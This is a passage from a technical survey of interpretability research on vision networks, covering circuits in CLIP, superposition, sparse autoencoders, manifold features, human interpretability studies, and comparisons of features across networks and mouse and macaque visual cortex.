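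Circuits for related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, share more edges than circuits for unrelated ones. But circuits also differ when they are found from different samples of photographs of the same class. Their overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined, is 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 100 edges each would therefore share roughly 75 to 89. Żukowska and colleagues believe the network has several partly overlapping ways to do the same job.

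### Blocking written words in CLIP

To find how written words mislead CLIP, Żukowska and colleagues applied Vi-CD to photographs with and without a misleading word. For each part of the resulting circuit, they computed the average change the word caused in its activations, then subtracted that component from the activations when the network classified new images.

With one large word on each image, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. The researchers chose the strength of the subtraction to cut success by about 90%, so the small side effects are more informative than the drop itself. Accuracy on images without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, and accuracy on images with text rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. Unlike the original attacks, this result supports the claim that the misleading information travels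 along identifiable connections.

The results for text along the image border are harder to assess. Żukowska and colleagues report that placing the word "orange" there succeeded on 83% of images in one test, but in another it succeeded on only 57% before the intervention.

### Circuits made of features

Vi-CD shows where information travels but not what it represents, because each node is a whole attention head or feed-forward step. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use smaller nodes in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They work with Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and replace each feed-forward step of its language part with a transcoder. A transcoder is trained to compute nearly the same output from a large set of features, of which only 48 are active at a time. For one picture and question, a program estimates how strongly each feature influences later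 ones, and human experts group the features into a circuit.

Yang and colleagues then switch features on or off, or move them from one circuit to another, and check how the answers change. Such a circuit shows what its parts respond to, but it applies to a single question, whereas Vi-CD finds one circuit for many photographs and scores it by accuracy. Yang and colleagues also intervene in the model with the transcoders, so their results are evidence about the original model only as far as the transcoders match it.

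Neither method guarantees a complete circuit. The circuit that *Metonymic Circuits* extracted from CLIP, for instance, depended on a few features outside it. Żukowska and colleagues also cite *Certified circuits* (2026), by Anani and colleagues, which guarantees that a circuit keeps the same neurons when the images used to find it change within limits. This guarantee would make circuits easier to reproduce, but the network could still have a second circuit that does the same job.

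## Whether the neuron is the right unit

A circuit of neurons is interpretable only if its neurons are, and some neurons are not. Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to dogs' heads in any pose is not polysemantic, because the many different pictures it responds to share a subject.

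Some polysemantic neurons may be accidents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that even neurons in a network with random weights may respond to several things. Olah and colleagues found a case in InceptionV1 that looks less accidental. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars fairly cleanly, from their windows and wheels. In the next layer, its car signal spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than feeding another clean car detector as one might expect.

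The network had therefore already separated cars from dogs, and then mixed them again. This counts against the idea that it mixes them because it can't separate them. It doesn't prove that the mixing is useful, since training could also produce mixing that was merely harmless. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing, which they call superposition, lets the network store more features than it has neurons by spreading a feature over neurons that also serve other features. A later layer can still tell a car from a dog by how strongly the shared neurons fire relative to one another, as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

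### Three features in two neurons

A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other. If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*. The simplest example to work through has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

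If the features have strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the two neurons hold *h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃. To recover feature *j*, a later unit takes the weighted sum *w_j* · *h* and replaces it by zero if it is negative. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½, so the result is

$$\hat x_j=\max\Big(0,\ x_j-\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j}x_i\Big)$$

| Features present, each with strength 1 | The two neurons | Sums before the cut | Recovered strengths |
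|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature comes back perfectly, because the ReLU removes the interference. Two features come back at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

Whether this arrangement helps depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected squared error is then 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Giving two features a neuron each and always guessing *p* for the third has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3. The error with superposition is about 65 times smaller at *p* = 0.01, but more than twice as large at *p* = 0.5.

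In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to squeeze invented features through a smaller number of neurons and rebuild them with a ReLU. When the features were often present, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them, sometimes in regular arrangements such as a triangle. Training can therefore lead to superposition when superposition reduces the error. But the features were artificial, so the experiment can't show how much superposition a network like InceptionV1 contains.

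### Random and rotated directions

If features can lie along any direction, a single neuron may be no more meaningful than a random mixture of neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at the images that most excite single neurons and those that most excite random mixtures, and the mixtures seemed just as meaningful.

Bau and colleagues reached a different conclusion with Network Dissection. They randomly rotated the activation space of a layer in AlexNet and scored each new axis as if it were a neuron. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. Yet the rotated axes matched fewer concepts than the original neurons did, and the number fell as the rotation increased.

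Olah and his co-authors report in *Feature Visualization* that, in their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. They hand-picked the random directions they show, so their pictures don't indicate how common interpretable ones are.

The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. A photograph can rank highest for a random direction because it strongly excites one or two neurons that happen to have large weights in that direction. The direction's apparent meaning then comes from those neurons. Network Dissection is stricter because it also counts the places in all the other images where the activation exceeds the threshold.

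The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which is also a reason to expect neurons to be special. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) develops this into a proof. It assumes that natural stimuli are made of a few distinct hidden causes at a time and that activations can't be negative, and shows that the statistically best code then has individual neurons that each correspond to one cause. The triangle above breaks the second assumption, since its neurons take negative values.

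So neurons are probably better than random directions, but that is a low standard. A learned set of directions could be better still.

### Learning the directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, called its dictionary. For the activation vector *x* at one position, it computes

$$f(x)=\max\big(0,\ W(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where the *d_i* are the directions and the *f_i* their strengths. In the form that *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies to vision transformers, training minimises

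$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Training uses no labels.

An SAE can halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Gorton prevents this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Bozoukov drops the penalty and keeps only the 32 strongest features for each activation vector. He chose this version to avoid dead features, which never activate and can make up as much as 90% of an ordinary SAE's dictionary.

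To train her SAEs, Gorton sampled InceptionV1's activations at ten positions in each ImageNet training photograph. Most positions show mainly background, so she sampled those with strong activations more often. For mixed3b, she used only the 5 × 5 branch, where Voss and colleagues had found all the curve-related channels, and her SAE decomposed the branch's 96 channels into 768 features.

Some of these features separate things that a neuron combines. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to object boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE splits it into a general boundary detector and one for fur at the same angle. Olah's group had been unable to categorise unit 44 of conv2d1. The SAE splits its response into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and edges.

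The additional curve detectors, which fill gaps between the known ones, are the best evidence because Gorton could test them with the same kind of drawn curves that Olah's group had used on neurons. The gaps were known beforehand and the response to the drawings can be measured directly, so this result depends less on anyone's impression of a set of pictures.

Unit 359 of mixed3b is a less settled case. It responds to curves at two very different orientations, and the SAE decomposed it mainly into three features: one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE. She trained two more SAEs with a larger λ, and as λ grew, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger. This fits her suspicion, but the experimenter chooses λ, and the trend doesn't show which value gives the network's real features.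 Finding that later layers use the two curves separately would be better evidence.

Gorton calls her paper an early report. She thinks its examples reflect a general trend but doesn't try to show this systematically.

### Features spread across branches

Gorton trained an SAE on all the parallel branches of InceptionV1's mixed3b layer together and found that many features spread across several branches. She had previously assumed that each feature would stay within one. She measured how much of each feature's direction lay in the 5 × 5 branch, ignoring negative weights. The shares ranged from nearly 0 to about 80%, with curve detectors among the highest. An SAE trained on one branch can therefore find real features, but it will miss others and give only part of the direction for many of those it finds.

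In a preliminary test, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, while in mixed5b only a small fraction of features were concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch. Bozoukov trained his sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4d, colour features are mostly in the 1 × 1 branch, and most features for animal parts have between 40% and 60% of their norm in the 5 × 5 branch.

He takes the second figure as a sign of specialisation, but it is hard to judge without a baseline. The 5 × 5 branch of mixed4d has 64 of the layer's 528 channels, or 12%. If the norm is the usual length of a vector, a direction spread evenly over all the channels would have √(64/528), or 35%, of its length there. By that measure, 40% is barely more than an even spread would give, though 60% is well above it.

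### Features as regions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a feature as one direction with a strength, which suits some features better than others. It suits the orientation of a curve poorly because orientation is circular. Curves at 1 degree and 359 degrees look almost the same, but they would be far apart on a straight line.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore treat a feature as a region of activation space with a few dimensions, such as a circle or a curved surface. They call these regions manifolds. On their account, an activation vector is the sum of one point from each feature present:

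$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S}z_g D_g$$

Here *S* is the small set of active features, *D_g* is a block of *b* directions and *z_g* is a list of *b* numbers. The length of *z_g* measures how strongly the feature is present, and the numbers give its position within the region. If a block for curves has two directions, (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, so they represent equally strong curves at different orientations. When *b* = 1, a block is an ordinary direction.

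A block-sparse featurizer is trained to rebuild activations from a few blocks. Fel and colleagues tried three versions:

- The vanilla version learns the directions freely and keeps the *k* blocks with the greatest length.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps *k* blocks, but the directions within a block must be at right angles, and the same directions serve to encode and decode.
- The group lasso version multiplies each block by max(0, 1 − θ/‖*z_g*‖). With θ = 1, the block (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), and any block shorter than 1 becomes zero.

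All three select a block by its length alone, so they can switch a feature on or off without favouring any position within it.

### A test on synthetic data

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They placed lines, circles, spheres and other shapes in a larger space and made each data point by adding points from a few of the shapes. They then measured how much of each shape's variance the best-matching block could reproduce.

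The three block-sparse versions reproduced between 0.93 and 0.97 of the variance, close to the ceiling of 0.99. An ordinary SAE reached about 0.53, because it split each shape across different directions. Two other recent methods with multi-dimensional features scored 0.71 and 0.38. Modifying them to be more like the block-sparse model raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.88.

This shows that the method can find such regions when they exist, but not that they exist in a vision network, because Fel and colleagues built the data according to the same model as the featurizers.

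### Blocks in real networks

No one knows the right answer for a real network, so Fel and colleagues compared the methods by description length, the number of bits needed to record an activation vector to a given accuracy. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from needing fewer bits to list which parts are active. Listing 2 active blocks out of 100 takes about 12 bits. If each block has three directions, listing the 6 active directions out of 300 individually takes about 40 bits.

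For the vision transformer DINOv3, blocks of several directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four directions did best. Even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it used about three on average. A short description is a reasonable sign that a model suits the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the network computes with the same parts or that a person can understand them.

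In another experiment, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving simulated sun and searched for blocks whose activity followed the lighting. One block tracked the amount of light falling on the object, whatever the object was, and another tracked the cast shadows. Some agreement is unsurprising because the search picked the best matches from a large dictionary, but agreement across a bunny, a teapot and a cow is harder to explain by chance.

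They also changed the position within a block while the image generator SDXL was drawing a pretzel, and the pretzels varied accordingly. This is evidence that the generator uses the block, though they judged the pictures only by eye.

### One curve feature or many

For InceptionV1's curve detectors, Fel and colleagues found that a single Grassmannian block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. As the orientation went through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split this loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn, and the first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

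These three waves are enough to build a family of separate detectors. Suppose neuron *i* prefers the orientation θ_i and computes

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(\theta-\theta_i)+\cos 2(\theta-\theta_i)+\cos 3(\theta-\theta_i)\big)$$

The sum is 3 at the preferred orientation, about 0.8 when the curve is 36 degrees off, and −1 when it is 90 or 180 degrees off. Each neuron therefore fires for a narrow range of orientations, although they all take weighted sums of the same six numbers, a sine and a cosine for each wave. The second wave doesn't change when a curve turns by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond similarly to a curve and its upside-down copy.

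On this view, the neurons and Gorton's extra features are samples from one continuous feature. The number of missing curve detectors would not be fixed, since a larger dictionary could always divide the circle of orientations more finely. Fel and colleagues call the many separate curve features an artefact of the SAE.

The waves are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because any family of detectors with the same smooth tuning, spaced evenly around a circle, produces a closed loop that splits into such waves. Fel and colleagues recognise a related problem, that enough waves can describe any pattern, and compare their result with a random baseline. But this comparison can't show whether a loop or ten separate detectors better describes the same activations. The network still applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, so a full account of how it computes with curves must include the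 neurons too.

### People compare neurons and learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, asked people to compare neurons with directions in a layer's activations. The researchers took about 80 neurons each from the networks ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they collected the 300 photographs that excite it most, factorised its layer's activations for these photographs into ten non-negative directions, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

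As in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, participants saw examples and contrasting photographs, then chose between two new photographs. In the first experiment, they could sometimes find the answer by elimination. For example, if all the contrasting photographs showed monkeys, the answer was the photograph without a monkey. The second and third experiments used contrasting photographs of similar subjects.

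| Network | Similar subjects for contrast | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions did better each time. People found them easier to understand in deeper layers than in earlier ones, but neurons showed no significant trend with depth. Colin and colleagues also estimated how much each unit affects the network's output. The directions mattered as much as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16, so they were relevant to the output as well as easier to understand.

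The comparison still favours the directions somewhat. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues fitted ten directions to photographs that excite it and kept only the dominant one. If a neuron responds to snow and to dogs, participants in the neuron condition may see both, while those in the direction condition may see only snow. The result therefore shows that a neuron's response often contains a clearer pattern, but not that a dictionary for the whole layer would be as clear. Colin and colleagues leave that question to future work.

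The choice of unit also affected which network seemed easier to understand. People did about equally well on the neurons of both networks, but better on ResNet50's directions than on VGG16's. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition, because its directions are spread over more neurons. On their index, which is 1 for a direction along a single neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over the whole layer, ResNet50's directions averaged 0.40 and VGG16's averaged 0.45. In a layer of 512 channels, these values would correspond to equal weights on about 195 and 166 channels.

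Zimmermann and colleagues studied nine networks and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. But they tested individual neurons, so they may have missed differences that learned directions would reveal. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that answers are easier to guess by elimination for some models than for others. Colin and colleagues reviewed their own trials and concluded that they had only partly removed this shortcut.

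### What a list of neurons leaves out

Dey, Tripp and colleagues object that neurons rarely fire alone, so a list of what each one responds to most strongly does not fully describe a layer. They titled a later version of their paper on tuning dimensions *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*.

The artificial edge filters in the earlier version differ only in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark). Independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently, recovered all three properties with three components. Principal component analysis (PCA) missed the angle. Non-negative factorisation, the technique Colin and colleagues rely on, recovered none of the three.

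Completeness is a weak argument against neurons if it means the share of a layer's variance that a few directions account for. PCA chooses its directions to maximise this share, so no *k* neurons can account for more variance than the first *k* components. For example, if two neurons always fire equally, one component accounts for all their variance and either neuron for only half. The PCA result for the edge filters also shows that directions can account for a lot of variance without matching the properties a person would want to know about.

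### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

An SAE finds the directions that its training objective rewards, which may not be the directions the network uses. In the triangle of three features, for example, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) when the first and second features are both present. The SAE can rebuild this vector with those two features, each at strength 1, or with a single feature of strength 1 along a new direction. Using the single feature halves the penalty. If the two features often occur together, the SAE may therefore add a direction for the pair, even though the data contains only three features.

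Colin and colleagues avoided SAEs partly because an SAE can learn directions with negative weights, and activations after a ReLU can't point in those directions. They also found SAEs too sensitive to their training settings. Other comparisons suggest that learning directions may matter more than using an SAE to learn them. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), SAE directions scored higher than neurons on an automatic measure of interpretability, but directions from K-means clustering scored higher still.

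*Automated Interpretability Metrics* reports that automatic measures of interpretability fail to distinguish trained transformers from random ones. A high score is therefore not evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the usual measures for vision sparse autoencoders (SAEs) agree. To score an SAE feature, the researchers cut photographs into patches and had a model caption each patch. A language model read the captions and the feature's activations for five photographs and proposed what the feature detects. The same or another language model then used that proposal to predict the feature's activations on ten more photographs. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A study with human participants supported this score as a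 measure of interpretability.

The established measures did not correlate with this score or with each other. Researchers who report only accurate reconstruction, few active features and nearly perpendicular directions therefore haven't shown that people can understand their features.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for trying neurons first. It says researchers have rarely measured how much SAEs improve on neurons when tracing circuits in language models. It recommends comparing every new dictionary method with neurons, and this would suit vision research just as well.

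### Features in what the network does next

In all the rival accounts so far, researchers look for features in a layer's activations. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), Walker, Humayun and colleagues object that a pattern can be easy to read from a layer even if later layers don't use it. They propose looking instead at how the network transforms its input.

A ReLU network follows a fixed linear rule as long as the same units stay above zero, and switches to another rule when one crosses it. Walker and colleagues summarise each rule by a vector called a centroid. If *J* is the matrix of gradients of a component's outputs with respect to its inputs, the centroid is

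$$\mu=J^{\top}\mathbf 1$$

which adds up the gradients of all the outputs. In the pair of opposite edge filters described earlier, the centroid is (1, −1) when the left pixel is brighter and (−1, 1) when the right pixel is brighter. Two pairs of pixels with very different brightness have the same centroid if the network treats them by the same rule. On this account, features are directions among the centroids.

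To test this, Walker and colleagues coloured pictures of clothing and varied how well the colour predicted the type of garment. They trained linear classifiers to read the colour from a network's activations or from its centroids. They report that centroids were less likely to indicate a colour feature when colour was irrelevant to the task. In vision transformers, SAEs trained on centroids also found sparser features that were more useful for other tasks.

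Centroids still depend on neurons. The formula adds up the gradients of individual outputs, so rotating the output space can change the centroid even though no information is lost. If one output equals the input and another equals its negative, their gradients cancel and the centroid is zero, even though a later layer could use either output.

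## Comparing features across networks and brains

The Distill articles describe curves, fur and dog heads mostly as they appear in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard for showing that other networks learn the same features. Researchers would have to characterise a feature, show that many networks contain it and not just a correlated feature, and then show that similar weights produce it in each network.

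Correlation isn't enough to show that two detectors respond to the same feature, because different features often occur together. Olah and colleagues give the example of detectors for fur texture and for dogs' bodies. Suppose the dog detector fires at 5% of positions, and the fur detector fires at all of these and at another 2%, on cats and bears. If each is either on or off, their correlation is 0.84, but only the fur detector would respond to a fur coat.

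*Zoom In* shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues had also seen a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on scenes, and in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch. They called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether such features were typical. The examples show that several networks have these detectors, but not what share of each network's other features has a counterpart elsewhere. There is even less evidence about the weights. The best evidence is that networks without a bottleneck also build high-low frequency detectors from a fine group and a coarse group of channels.

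### Matching neurons one to one

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues measured how many units in one network have a counterpart in another. They trained four close copies of AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs, varying only the random starting weights, and all four reached an accuracy of nearly 59%. For each unit in one network, they searched the same layer of another network for the unit whose activations correlated most strongly with its own across images and positions.

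| Layer | Units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

The best matches in the first layers were nearly perfect, but most units in the last three layers had no close counterpart, even though the networks shared a design and a training set. The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

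A unit without a match may still carry information that the other network has. Suppose a unit in one network sums four independent units of equal variance in the other, with equal weights. The summing unit's correlation with each of the four is only 1/√4 = 0.5, although together they predict it perfectly. Li and colleagues tested for such cases by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that favours using few of them. Predicting a unit took 4.7 units on average in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. In conv3 to conv5 the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

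The early layers therefore seem to share small groups of units as well as single ones. Curve detectors suggest how two networks could have the same feature without having the same neurons. Both networks could cover the full circle of orientations, but with detectors tuned to different angles.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for matches between much more varied models. They include convolutional networks and transformers, trained with class labels, with captions or with no labels at all, and three image generators. The method works as follows:

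1. Have a generator make 1,600 pictures, and run the other networks on them.
2. Correlate every unit in the generator with every unit in each of the other networks, in any layer, across pictures and positions.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
4. Keep the generator's units that have a partner in every network, and merge those that do the same job.

This typically left about 50 concepts, such as object contours, skin tone, the colour red or a person's hand. The number is small for models with thousands of units because a unit counted only if it had a match in every network.

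Some of the matches could arise because different features often appear together. The researchers made some of their lists from pictures of a single ImageNet class, such as the Briard, a breed of dog. In pictures of Briards, detectors for fur, dogs and large dark shapes would often fire in the same places. The researchers warn of spurious matches. In one picture, a unit in the generator and its partner in another network both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, but none was visible. This is stronger evidence against the label "tongue" than against the match, since the two units agreed even in an unusual case. Both may detect the lower part of a dog's mouth.

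### Shared neurons in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked whether larger models share more neurons. Their vision models were transformers with about 80 million to 5 billion weights. They matched each one with an image generator of similar size, on 50,000 generated pictures, and counted only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single best match. The number of shared neurons *R* grew with the number of neurons *N* as

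$$R=cN^{\alpha}$$

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest models to the largest, *N* grew about 15-fold, from 40,000 to 600,000. By this formula the number of shared neurons would grow four- to sevenfold, while their share of all neurons would fall to somewhere between a quarter and a little under half of what it was. A catalogue of one model's shared neurons would therefore cover less and less of its larger successors.

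Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no trend with size. The trend also disappeared when they corrupted the alignment between the two models' inputs, so the matching procedure alone doesn't produce it. These controls don't rule out pairs like the fur and dog detectors, though, because such pairs would form only in trained networks and would match only when both networks see the same pictures. A neuron's best match can also be weak.

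Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank the features by importance and assume that the feature of rank *r* has importance *r*^(−β), with β above 1. If *s_r* measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates feature *r*, the network is supposed to maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a blurred feature is worth more than perfecting one that is already clean. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, which gives

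$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

up to a cutoff rank *r*₀, and zero beyond it. The total isolation grows roughly as *r*₀^β, so *r*₀ grows as *N*^(1/β). With β = 2, a network needs four times as many neurons to isolate twice as many features. The neurons that isolate a feature are the ones that should match between networks, because each network mixes the remaining features in its own way.

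The observed α fits this model if β lies between about 1.4 and 2, but this is weak support because the researchers did not measure β separately. The model also predicts that shared neurons become cleaner as networks grow. To test this, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, a model that can read images, the 20 pictures that most excited each neuron and asked whether they had one coherent feature in common. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the proportion of shared neurons that passed rose with model size, while the proportion of other neurons that passed fell. This agrees with the prediction, though the test covered only the pictures that excited each neuron most.

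### Comparing layers and learned directions

Researchers can also compare whole layers, which avoids the need to pair up neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). It asks whether two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. If *X* and *Y* hold the two layers' activations, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted, the simplest version is

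$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two layers give the same pattern of similarities and 0 if the layers are uncorrelated.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network from different starting weights, then tested how often different similarity measures matched a layer in one copy to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA did so in 99.3% of cases, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most about 15% for several measures based on canonical correlation, an older technique. Networks trained on two different sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had similar early layers but not later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the similarity in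 early layers comes from training.

These results support universality for layers, but they can't show that two networks share particular features. CKA doesn't change if one layer's activation space is rotated, so it can be 1 even if no neuron in one network resembles any neuron in the other. It also gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 10, and each also has nine directions of its own with a variance of 1. Their CKA is 100/109, or 0.92, although they share only one direction in ten. In the networks Kornblith and colleagues studied, the shared part similarly had far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the last hidden layer it had about ten, the number of classes.

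Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, compare directions instead. Their sparse autoencoder learns a single list of concepts for three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images with text) and a classifier trained on ImageNet. Each network *i* has its own encoder Ψ⁽ⁱ⁾, which turns its activations *A*⁽ⁱ⁾ into concept strengths, and its own set of directions *D*⁽ⁱ⁾. At each training step, the program picks one network at random, encodes its activations for a batch of images, and tries to rebuild the activations of all three from the result:

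$$\text{loss}=\sum_{j}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert$$

The method found shared concepts for colours, basic shapes, parts of objects and whole objects in the networks' final layers. More widely shared concepts tended to matter more for reconstructing the activations. Some shared concepts did not appear when the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each network, and DINOv2 had some concepts that the other two networks lacked.

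The training objective partly imposes this agreement, because it rewards any concept that helps to predict one network's activations from another's. If fur and dogs usually occur together, one entry in the list could stand for fur in DINOv2 and for dogs in SigLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues provide a way to look for such cases. They choose one concept and use MACO to synthesise, for each network, a picture that activates it. If one network's pictures show fur on its own and another's show whole dogs, the entry links two correlated features rather than representing one shared feature. The comparison depends on interpreting the pictures correctly, and people often misjudge what synthesised pictures show.

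### Images synthesised for living neurons

Researchers can't compute gradients through a brain, so they can't synthesise an image for a living neuron directly. They use an artificial network as a stand-in:

1. Record neurons while an animal looks at many images.
2. Fit a network to predict each neuron's response from the image.
3. Synthesise an image that maximises the predicted response of one neuron.
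4. Show the image to the animal and record the neuron again.

The last step matters more here than it would for an artificial network, because an error in the model of a neuron may produce a picture that does not excite the real neuron. A picture synthesised for InceptionV1 does excite the chosen channel, since the program computes the activation in InceptionV1 itself.

Two studies from 2019 carried out all four steps. Edgar Walker and colleagues found that their synthesised images excited neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice significantly more than control images did. Many of the synthesised images looked quite different from the striped Gabor patterns that textbooks associate with this area. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo studied V4, a later visual area, in macaques. Their images raised activity at chosen recording sites above the levels that natural images had produced.

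These experiments are much better evidence than the pictures alone that synthesised images can reveal causes, because the neurons played no part in the synthesis. They are less direct evidence for universality. The mouse study trained its whole network on the neurons' responses, so any likeness between the two came from the recordings. The macaque study built on a network trained to classify photographs, and its success suggests that such a network has features useful for describing V4. But its predictions combined many of the network's units, so they don't show that any single unit has a counterpart in the brain.

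### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

Olah and colleagues proposed a harder test in 2020. If researchers found a previously unknown feature in an artificial network and then discovered it in a brain, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors can't provide such evidence, because neuroscientists already believed that brains have them. Some neuroscientists suggested looking for high-low frequency detectors, which had surprised Olah's group.

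In 2023, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, by Zhiwei Ding and colleagues, described mouse neurons that come close. The team extended Edgar Walker's method by synthesising several images for each neuron that all excited it strongly but differed from one another as much as possible. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* does much the same for a channel. They then confirmed in mice that the images excited the neurons. The images revealed receptive fields with two parts. One part responded to a texture wherever its light and dark patches fell, while the other required a fixed pattern. In natural images that excited the neurons strongly, the line between the two parts tended to follow object boundaries where the spatial frequency changed.

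The neurons in InceptionV1 and in mice are partly alike. Both respond to different frequencies on their two sides, and both could help to find the edge of an object. But in InceptionV1 each side gets its input from a cluster of channels that respond to a range of frequencies mostly regardless of the waves' angle, while the mouse neurons are tolerant on only one side. The 2020 suggestion also didn't specify how close a match would have to be, so it is hard to say whether the mouse neurons confirm it.

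The responses don't show how the neurons are wired either. To meet the standard Olah and colleagues set, researchers would still have to show that the mouse neurons combine inputs for fine and coarse texture as the network does. If the neurons don't, mice and networks may have developed similar responses with different wiring, perhaps because blurred backgrounds and textured objects make frequency a useful clue for both.

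### Pictures for a model of the human brain

Bladon and Bent's work on human vision stops at the third step. They synthesised pictures for TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI scans, which measure brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. TRIBE v2 takes its input features from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, instead of processing images itself, and predicts the response at about 20,000 points on the cortex.

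The predicted responses of neighbouring regions are correlated, so a picture that maximises one region's response tends to excite many others. Bladon and Bent therefore maximised the mean response of the chosen region minus that of the rest of the cortex. They used no image generator, so a generator can't have introduced the faces in their pictures for the fusiform face area.

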